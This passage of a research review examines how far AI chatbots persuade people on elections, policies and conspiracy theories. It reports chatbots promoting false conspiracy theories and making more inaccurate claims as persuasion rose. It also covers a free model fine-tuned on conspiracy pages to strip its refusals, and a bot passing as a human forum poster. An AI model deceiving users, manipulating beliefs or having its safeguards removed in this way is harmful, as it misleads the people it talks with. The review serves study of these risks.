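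### Conversations about candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations on a harder subject, the choice between two candidates in a national election. The researchers ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference from 0 (for one candidate) to 100 (for the other), then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The conversation took about six minutes in the American experiment, according to AEI. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and rely on facts.

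| Election | Participants | Distance between the rival chatbots' groups (0–100 scale) | Difference in intended vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish effects are for the standard version of the chatbot, which only some of the participants used.

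Everyone in these three experiments talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, so the table compares people who heard opposite arguments. If the opposing chatbots were equally effective, each moved opinion by half the difference shown, or about 1.4 points in the United States and about five points in Canada and Poland. On that assumption, a conversation about Harris and Trump moved opinion less than one of Bai and colleagues' short texts about a smoking ban.

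The American average also includes people who already supported the chatbot's candidate and had little room to move. The 3.9-point shift towards Harris was among likely Trump voters only. That figure fits Lin and colleagues' regression, which implies a gap of about 3.7 points between Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and those who talked to the pro-Trump one, and a gap of about 2.2 points among Harris supporters.

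The researchers suggest that American voters had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. A fourth experiment, with 501 people in Massachusetts, supports this. It concerned a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which few voters had heard debated for years. This time the people with strong views had a proper comparison group. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot in favour of the proposal ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those in the comparison group. Strong supporters moved 5.6 points the other way after talking to a chatbot that argued against it. Among everyone else, people who talked to the chatbot in favour ended up 22.7 points more supportive than people who talked to the one against.

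The effect didn't detectably extend to the opponents' views on legalising cannabis, even though they had just discussed other drugs. There were only 99 strong opponents, so the estimated 14.8-point effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

These conversations moved opponents more than supporters, the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found with static messages. The conversations therefore tended to pull people towards the middle. On an unfamiliar issue, even strong opponents moved a long way. But the chatbots argued for mainstream candidates and a lawful ballot proposal, so the result doesn't show that chatbots could pull moderates towards an extreme.

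The researchers had told the American chatbots to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and discourage opponents from voting, but only the encouragement had a detectable effect. Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris one. Most participants were already certain to vote, and the gains came mainly from the rest.

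Lin and colleagues also asked how warmly people felt towards each side, which bears on affective polarisation. In the United States, which chatbot a person had talked to made no detectable difference. In Canada, people who had talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot felt 3.9 points warmer towards the Conservatives and 2.2 points cooler towards the Liberals than people who had talked to the pro-Carney chatbot. In Poland, the differences in warmth towards the candidates' voters were about five points. Without a neutral group, we can't tell whether the chatbots warmed people to their own candidate's side or cooled them towards the other.

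### What remains after a month

The researchers questioned the American participants again more than a month later, and 84 per cent replied. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two of the study's referees, reports that roughly a third of the effect remained, but the evidence for that figure is weaker than it sounds.

Lin and colleagues estimated how much of the effect lasted by checking how well each person's change in opinion straight after the conversation predicted their change a month later. On average, each point of immediate change went with 0.34 points of change after a month. The figure would be 0.25 if everyone who didn't answer the follow-up had gone back to their original view.

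People don't answer such questions exactly. A voter whose real position is always 50 might mark 46 before the conversation and 50 on both later occasions, which the calculation treats as a four-point effect that lasted in full. Another voter with the same real position might mark 50, then 54, then 50, which looks like a four-point effect that vanished. With equal numbers of both kinds, half of the apparent effect seems to last even though the chatbot changed nobody's position. The researchers adjusted for people's first answers, but this barely helps when the errors are small compared with the differences between voters. They also tested the method on simulated data, but the simulated people made no errors before or just after the conversation.

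Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. A month later, the difference between them had shrunk to 26 per cent of its original size, or about three-quarters of a point on the 100-point scale, and could have been due to chance. Lin and colleagues correctly reply that a faded effect is hard to detect in a smaller sample. One measure still showed a difference. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were three percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, though there was no matching difference for Trump.

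A quarter is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much of the shift lasted, but the true figure could be zero. The month-long follow-up covered only the American presidential experiment, so it is unknown how long the larger shifts in Canada and Poland lasted.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a 43-second video of a person arguing for the same policy, and a comparison group watched a non-political video. Compared with that group, support for the policy was 20.3 percentage points higher after the AI conversations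 and 13.5 points higher after the video of a person arguing for it.

Those figures are much larger than the two to four points in Bai and colleagues' experiments, partly because they measure something different. Chen and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with the policy on a five-point scale, then counted everyone who agreed at all as a supporter and everyone else, including the undecided, as a non-supporter.

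If 20 people out of 100 move one step, from undecided to mild agreement, and nobody else moves, support rises by 20 percentage points. The average answer rises by only 0.2 steps, which is five points on a scale from 0 to 100 where each step is 25 points.

The paper also gives results for the full five-point scale, which the last column below converts to 0–100.

| Treatment | Extra people on the persuader's side, in percentage points | Shift in the average answer (0–100 scale) |
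|---|---|---|
| Immigration, AI conversation | 20.3 | 14.2 |
| Immigration, human video | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| Minimum wage, AI conversation | 13.6 | 13.0 |

On immigration, the AI's advantage over the video shrinks from 50 per cent to 37 per cent on the full scale. The 43-second video also had a surprisingly large effect, shifting opinion by ten points on the 100-point scale, while Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. But the researchers asked about tuition fees for immigrants, a much narrower question than whom to vote for, and they asked straight afterwards. Almost any competent argument may look powerful in that setting, so the AI's advantage over the video is more informative than the size of either effect.

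The minimum wage comparison is weaker. The chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $15 an hour, but a fault meant that the people assigned to watch the human video saw a blank page. Chen and colleagues moved those people into the comparison group and instead used a result from their earlier experiment, in which a similar video had an effect of 9.7 points. After they reweighted that sample to resemble the new one, the video's effect fell to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was therefore 2.3 times that of the adjusted video but only 1.4 times that of the unadjusted one. The adjustment changes the result a lot, even though the researchers say the two samples differed only slightly.

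The AI also had far more time. The survey allowed up to 500 seconds for a conversation, and the chatbot typically wrote 614 words, while a 43-second video holds about 110 at an ordinary speaking pace. A fairer comparison would be with a person who could argue for as long as the chatbot and respond to what the participant wrote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) makes that comparison, and according to its title, the AI was more persuasive. If the result holds up, extra time can't fully explain the AI's advantage.

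### Newer models

Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people and no human video. Participants could not give neutral answers beforehand, and each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table gives the effects in percentage points, averaged across both issues and both sides of each.

| Model | Overall | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
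|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall ranking resembles that of the first experiment, in which an earlier Claude model was the most persuasive on both issues, but the order depends on the instructions. GPT-5 did best when the researchers simply told the models to persuade. Telling the models to use information cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half but made Claude and Grok more persuasive. Lin and colleagues found that forbidding their chatbots to use facts removed more than half of the effect in Canada and Poland, so facts can matter even if asking for more of them doesn't always help.

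All four models were much better at winning opponents over to the two policies, which are the more liberal positions, than at turning supporters against them. Claude's effect was 26.2 points among opponents and 11.8 among supporters. The models may argue the liberal side better, but the two groups were different people, and those who started out opposed may have been easier to move.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. They compare their new results with their earlier experiment, in which Claude 3.5 did no better than human campaign material. Grok 4 took part in both new experiments, so the other models can also be compared against it. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect was 1.25 times Grok's in August and 1.56 times in November, after Sonnet 4.5 had replaced Sonnet 4. The effect of OpenAI's model rose from 0.92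 to 1.36 times Grok's. Both changes suggest that newer models are more persuasive, but the margins of error are wide, and the chatbots argued only one side of the issue in August.

Safeguards rarely stopped the models from arguing a political side. Every chatbot in the first experiment agreed to argue its assigned side. In the second, Claude declined once and discussed both sides instead. These were ordinary policy debates, however, and the models might well respond differently to a request to argue for political violence.

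### What the survey setting adds and hides

Chen and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. People who accept such work have agreed to pay attention, while an uninterested voter can close a campaign's chatbot after one message. In their replies to referees, published with the reviews as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues concede that getting opponents to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge, and that people who join survey panels may be unusually easy to persuade. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that Americans and Britons find political outreach less acceptable when it comes from AI.

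Drop-outs are a smaller worry. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, up to 2 per cent of the people who talked to each chatbot gave no final answer, compared with less than half a per cent in the other groups. Even if none of the drop-outs had been persuaded, the effects would hardly change.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. In Chen and colleagues' published sample conversation, the chatbot introduces itself as an AI designed to "discuss and persuade". According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but the researchers told the referees that they had described the AI as neutral and non-judgemental and said the purpose was to see how people and AI interact.

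Either way of introducing the chatbot could exaggerate its effect. People who are told its aim know which answer is wanted, and people who are promised neutrality may trust a partisan argument more readily. Comparing rival chatbots doesn't remove the problem, because each group might give the answer its own chatbot argued for. The comparison with a human campaign video is more reliable, because viewers can guess the video's purpose just as easily.

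In most of these experiments, people also heard only one side. A voter who talks to one party's chatbot may see the other party's advertisement the next day, and the effects could partly cancel out, which a survey taken minutes after the conversation cannot measure.

The averages may also overstate the effect on committed activists. Lin and colleagues consistently found smaller effects among people more involved in politics, and larger ones among those who trusted AI. The yes-or-no measure can't detect any hardening of views, because somebody who goes from mild to strong agreement counts as unchanged. Chen and colleagues call for tests of whether models polarise people.

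Nearly all of these results are also based on what people say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments that measured what people did after chatbots encouraged them to sign real petitions on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. These conversations raised the share who signed by more than ten percentage points compared with talking to an AI about something non-political. That increase is harder to attribute to politeness than a change on a rating scale.

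Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and again across eight persuasion strategies, the effect on people's opinions was uncorrelated with the effect on whether they signed a petition. People who learned more from a conversation tended to change their opinion more, but were no more likely to sign. A chatbot could therefore get people to act without first making their views more extreme, which fits McCauley and Moskalenko's separation of opinion from action. But signing a petition is legal and takes a few seconds, so it is weak evidence of whether a chatbot could talk anyone into something dangerous.

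## What makes AI persuasion stronger, and what happens to accuracy?

A campaign that wants a more persuasive chatbot can use a larger model, train it to persuade, give it better instructions or tell it about the person it is talking to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much each adds to persuasiveness in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They collected 76,977 responses in three UK experiments from December 2024 to May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political statements.

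Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes to a chatbot that tried to persuade them. A comparison group had no such conversation. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and its access to personal information to estimate the effect of each separately.

### Four ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

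The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power used to train it. Commercial models also differ in their later training, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers gave a set of freely available models the same training in ordinary conversation. The largest of these had needed about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. In this set, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points of persuasion. Among commercial models, size made no reliable difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which are probably much larger.

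To test post-training, the researchers first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this barely changed how persuasive the models were. A reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion, worked better. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model, from about six points to nine, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An extremist group could use this method without a commercial model, but it would need a reward model, and the researchers trained theirs on 56,283 conversations.

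Telling the chatbot to provide facts and evidence worked best of the eight sets of instructions. Two well-known psychological techniques, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the simplest instruction, which just told the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could.

Some chatbots personalised their replies using the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. More elaborate versions also used details such as age, party and trust in AI, either to train the model or to help the reward model choose replies. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than one point.

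| Change | Effect without it | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power (all models) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Reward model, free models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 |

### Packing a reply with facts

Hackenburg and colleagues think facts explain much of this pattern. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested, and 75 per cent among commercial models.

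But the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and an instruction to use facts can also change a reply's length and tone. Chen and colleagues found that such an instruction made GPT models less persuasive. The number of claims explains little of the reward model's success. In the free models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point, but persuasion rose by 2.3 points. The reward model must have been choosing replies that were more persuasive for some other reason.

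*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides stronger evidence that the volume of information matters. Its human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds.

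In a second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit reduced words, speed and claims together, so we can't tell which mattered most. But participants' ratings of argument strength and how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

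Making more claims might be more persuasive because each claim adds a little, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A long list is also more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. If this last explanation is right, it would help explain why personal information adds so little, because a chatbot that makes 25 claims doesn't need to know in advance which one will work.

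Most of AI's persuasive effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiments with debaters and other human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Why conversation doesn't always win

Argyle and colleagues expected both tailoring and conversation to make GPT-4 more persuasive. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. The AI argued against each participant's existing opinion unless that opinion was neutral. One group read a generic argument, and a second read an argument that GPT-4 had tailored to their background and politics. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the chatbot argued directly. A fourth group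 talked with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

The generic text, the tailored text and the direct conversation were about equally effective, although the researchers had predicted that each method would work better than the one before it. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest method and had no detectable effect on views about immigration.

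By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points more than a 200-word text by the same model. The difference was 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues' experiments were large enough to detect differences of that size, so chance probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree.

The amount of information might explain why conversations persuaded people more than texts did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study but not in Argyle and colleagues'. Argyle and colleagues asked a model to summarise the main argument in each conversation or text, and found that the content was much the same in all four groups. Their interviewing chatbot wasn't allowed to introduce new arguments, and the direct one was told to imitate the way ordinary citizens persuade each other. Most of Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots had no such restrictions and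 could keep adding facts for up to ten turns. If persuasion depends mainly on facts, a conversation is more persuasive than a text only when it delivers more of them. A direct test would compare a conversation with a text that makes the same claims. The topics may matter too, since both of Argyle and colleagues' were highly divisive, while the other study covered many less familiar policies.

Argyle and colleagues also asked whether participants saw their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, people moved towards the other side's position but did not gain respect for those who held it. So AI arguments can reduce ideological polarisation without much reducing hostility between the two sides. Conversations about schools did increase respect, perhaps because the chatbot often argued for tolerance.

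### Personal data and invented statistics

Some researchers still consider personalisation powerful. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls its role "decisive", and cites a finding by Salvi and colleagues that it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent. If 30 per cent of people would have changed their minds anyway, an increase in odds of that size would raise the share to only about 44 per cent. The study also compared an AI that had personal data with human debaters who had none, so the figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of facing an AI.

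*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to personality or values can persuade better than generic ones, but that other large studies found little gain over strong generic prompts. Personal data may therefore help most when the generic message is weak. Argyle reports that Lin and colleagues found no gain from personalisation in their election experiments.

Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, tested personal data and invented statistics separately and together. Each of their 33 participants had four debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, and read two fixed arguments, each on a different topic. In the debates with statistics, the model was allowed to make up figures if it couldn't find real ones.

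| What participants met | Share who moved towards the argument | Average shift on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, no special method | 42.7% | 0.78 |
| Debate with statistics | 43.5% | 0.82 |
| Debate with personal data | 34.0% | 0.48 |
| Debate with both | 51.0% | 1.15 |
| Text by AI | 45.9% | 0.72 |
| Text by a person | 32.1% | 0.83 |

The margin of error on each percentage is about 17 points either way, so even the difference between the best debate and the human text could be chance. The human text produced a slightly larger average shift than the plain debate. The combined version also had three copies of the model discuss each reply before one of them wrote it, so its higher score may come from better planning.

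Timm and colleagues suggest that statistics alone did little because the model often picked ones that wouldn't appeal to its opponent. For example, it told one person who wanted stricter climate reporting rules how much the rules would cost companies. The explanation seems plausible, but 33 people are too few to show whether lies tailored to the listener persuade better than facts tailored the same way.

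### What happens to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims that their chatbots had made in the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional fact-checkers independently assessed 198 of the messages, and their average accuracy scores correlated strongly with the model's, at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. However, all 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so this test is weaker evidence that the scores for other models are reliable.

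The average accuracy score was 77, and 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The most persuasive versions were less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the same instruction lowered the accurate share from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

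Some kinds of training had a similar cost, but persuasion and accuracy didn't always conflict.

| Change | Points of persuasion | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, free models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Larger free model, same training | +1.8 per tenfold increase | Higher |

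Larger free models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so a chatbot doesn't have to lose accuracy to become more persuasive. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o reduced accuracy the most, but the researchers couldn't see what those changes were.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and use of personal data. Conversations with this combination moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims and 16 accurate ones per conversation, compared with about one and five in the average conversation.

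The falsehoods may be a side effect of producing so many claims, since a model that has used the strongest evidence has only weaker material left. Among versions that made the same number of claims, those that made more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive either, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it barely tested the effect of fabrication.

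In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants seldom noticed the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied. People felt they had learned a lot from false claims as often as from true ones.

### Who gains if facts do the work?

If facts persuade better than psychological targeting does, moderates might seem to benefit. An extremist would have to produce evidence, because knowing people's fears and personalities wouldn't be enough to win them over. A model that sticks to the truth can also say more in support of a position with plenty of good evidence than in support of a baseless conspiracy theory.

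However, that favours well-supported positions, which aren't always moderate, and it depends on the model being honest. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots allowed to lie raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the increase by about two-thirds, while its arguments against the theories remained roughly as effective. Truth therefore has an advantage when whoever controls the model insists on it, but a propagandist running a free model has no reason to.

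Accurate claims can also mislead. Someone campaigning against a minority could list 25 real crimes by its members without saying how rare such crimes are. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues on agreeable chatbots, one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme, while validation without facts did not. A rule against false statements would do little to stop this kind of persuasion.

Moderates also need people to trust the source of their facts. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Extremist groups could use similar warnings to make their followers less receptive to chatbots that challenge their views.

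Hackenburg and colleagues tested ordinary political positions and removed statements they considered inappropriate, so none of this shows that many facts can persuade people to accept extremism. Facts can change what someone believes about immigration or crime, but they can't settle whether violence is justified.

Facts also seem less useful for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, telling the chatbot to give information about the issue raised petition signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight strategies. The others raised it by about 20. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the cause, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already did. If the same pattern holds for extremist causes, a recruiter who wants sympathisers to act may gain little from a chatbot that supplies facts,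 whether true or invented.

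## Can AI systems move people towards conspiracy theories and extremism?

Researchers can't ethically try to turn volunteers into extremists. The closest they have come is testing whether chatbots can change belief in conspiracy theories, which Dukić and colleagues describe as a bridge between vague grievances and organised extremist ideologies. Somebody can believe that NASA faked the moon landings without hating anyone, so these experiments test only part of the path to extremism. Other researchers have posed as extremists and recorded how chatbots answer, but these tests don't measure how the answers affect readers.

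### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The first large experiments found that a chatbot could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, using evidence tailored to each person, while a comparison group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, so somebody who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically end at about 64, still inclined to believe. The effect lasted two months and also occurred in people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

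In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about its data. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had not screened participants according to the rules in their article, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analysis shrank from 2,190 people to 2,044, but the effect's size and persistence stayed the same. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments. The immediate effect therefore looks sound. The evidence that it lasts is thinner, because only one of the two original experiments, with 748 people, included the two-month follow-up.

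The method also works on beliefs closer to extremism. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that belief fell among Americans who endorsed such a theory. The experiment had 1,224 participants. Rand (2025), one of the researchers, announced it under a title that claims it reduced antisemitism itself. That would be the more important result, because hostility to a group is closer to extremism than belief in a plot is.

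Facts seem to account for much of the debunking conversation's effect. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. But *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* found that believers also became less certain after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on the weak points in their own beliefs.

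A harder test is a conspiracy theory so new that nobody has gathered the evidence against it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump (472 people) and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Conversations with a chatbot lowered belief by about seven points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about six compared with reading a list of known facts. After the attack on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on advising people not to jump to conclusions.

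The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, another gunman hid on Trump's property. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was about three points lower.

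The conversations about Kirk did not change support for political violence. Support was already close to the bottom of the scale in every group, even though all the participants suspected a conspiracy behind a political murder. Most people who believe in a cover-up are evidently far from justifying violence, so a chatbot could raise or lower that belief in many people without much changing the number of violent extremists.

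### Talking people into them

In four further experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a chatbot to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false. The table shows how far average belief moved on a 100-point scale.

| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
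|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The instructions allowed the chatbots to lie in every row except the third. OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-4o made no real difference, since the standard version agreed to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. Models that made more false claims weren't obviously more persuasive. Of the three newer models in the table, Gemini had the smallest effect when it argued for a theory, although 89 per cent of its claims were false. Claude had the largest effect, and 41 per cent of its claims were false.

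By contrast, when the researchers told GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 per cent. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. A company can evidently build a chatbot that resists this kind of misuse.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments worked partly in a similar way. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model failed to make the case for the theory, often because the facts led it to argue against it. In the rest, it was still nearly two-thirds as persuasive as usual, because it chose true facts that pointed to a false conclusion.

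An average rise of 12 to 14 points mostly means that undecided people came to think the theory might have some truth in it. In the first experiment, participants started at 55 on average and ended just under 70. Only 7 per cent moved 40 points or more towards belief, but a shift that large can take someone from undecided to nearly certain. When the chatbot argued against the theory, 16 per cent moved that far away from belief.

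Some of these new beliefs were easily reversed. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation that corrected the false claims. Everyone the chatbots had misled received such a correction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people almost six points more sceptical than they had been at the start.

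The researchers made those corrections within minutes and admitted that the chatbot had misled people, which a propagandist wouldn't do. The corrections were ethically necessary, but because of them nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Debunking effects persisted for two months in the 2024 study, whereas most of the effect of ordinary political persuasion fades within a month. Belief in a new conspiracy theory could follow either pattern.

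People were also reluctant to repeat what they had come to believe. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by about nine points, which could be due to chance. There was no detectable change after Gemini argued for it. If people behave the same way on real platforms, chatbots that persuade people in private would add fairly little to the number of conspiracy posts.

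People who trusted AI moved further in either direction, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political identity made no reliable difference. But everyone in these experiments had picked a theory they were already partly open to, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote it. The results therefore show what a dishonest operator could achieve with an undecided person who agrees to talk. They don't show whether a chatbot could win over a sceptic or make a firm believer more extreme.

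### A model trained on conspiracy material

If commercial chatbots refuse to help an extremist group, the group could train a free model instead. In October 2026, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reported an experiment with such models. The researchers took a small version of Llama that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it on web pages from conspiracy sites. They also trained a second version on persuasive arguments, and a third on both those arguments and pairs of stronger and weaker ones. Then 835 Americans read texts on ten questions, spending at least 45 seconds on each text, and rated their agreement before and after.

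| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement (scale points) |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same, plus persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, plus pairs of arguments | 0.185 |

The questions included whether Washington, DC should become a state and whether the penny should stay in circulation. The experiment didn't measure belief in conspiracies, so it can't show that a model trained this way spreads them. Even the altered model refused an instruction to write persuasively, so the researchers trained it on the conspiracy pages, which made it comply.

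After that, training on ordinary argument increased the effect more than training on conspiracy material did. It raised the effect by 73 per cent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The conspiracy-trained model's advantage over the neutral text was smaller, at about two standard errors, which is close to what chance could produce.

It is also puzzling that GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, since even GPT-3 moved opinions in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. A supplementary analysis in the same paper does put GPT-4 ahead of the neutral text. The researchers hadn't registered their plan in advance, and they measured opinions only immediately after participants read the texts. The safest conclusion is that a small team can remove a free model's refusals and make it somewhat more persuasive.

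To recruit anyone, such a model would also have to sound authentic. *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele's chapter on extremists' use of the technology, cites studies by Baele and colleagues as evidence that models can produce even niche extremist content. McGuffie and Newhouse had already judged that GPT-3's imitations would pass as genuine in extremist communities. The chapter's best evidence on how readers respond comes from 2022, when the developer Yannic Kilcher trained a model on three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. A bot then used the model to publish tens of thousands of posts there, and users took a long time to work out why the board had become so busy.

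Baele treats the readers' slowness to notice the machine as proof that its posts were credible. It does show that a machine could pass as a regular on that board, but posters there are anonymous, so the machine had no history or reputation to fake. The readers had already chosen to be there, and they received more replies that agreed with them. The stunt was not designed to test whether this made any of them more extreme.

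### What chatbots write when a user sounds extreme

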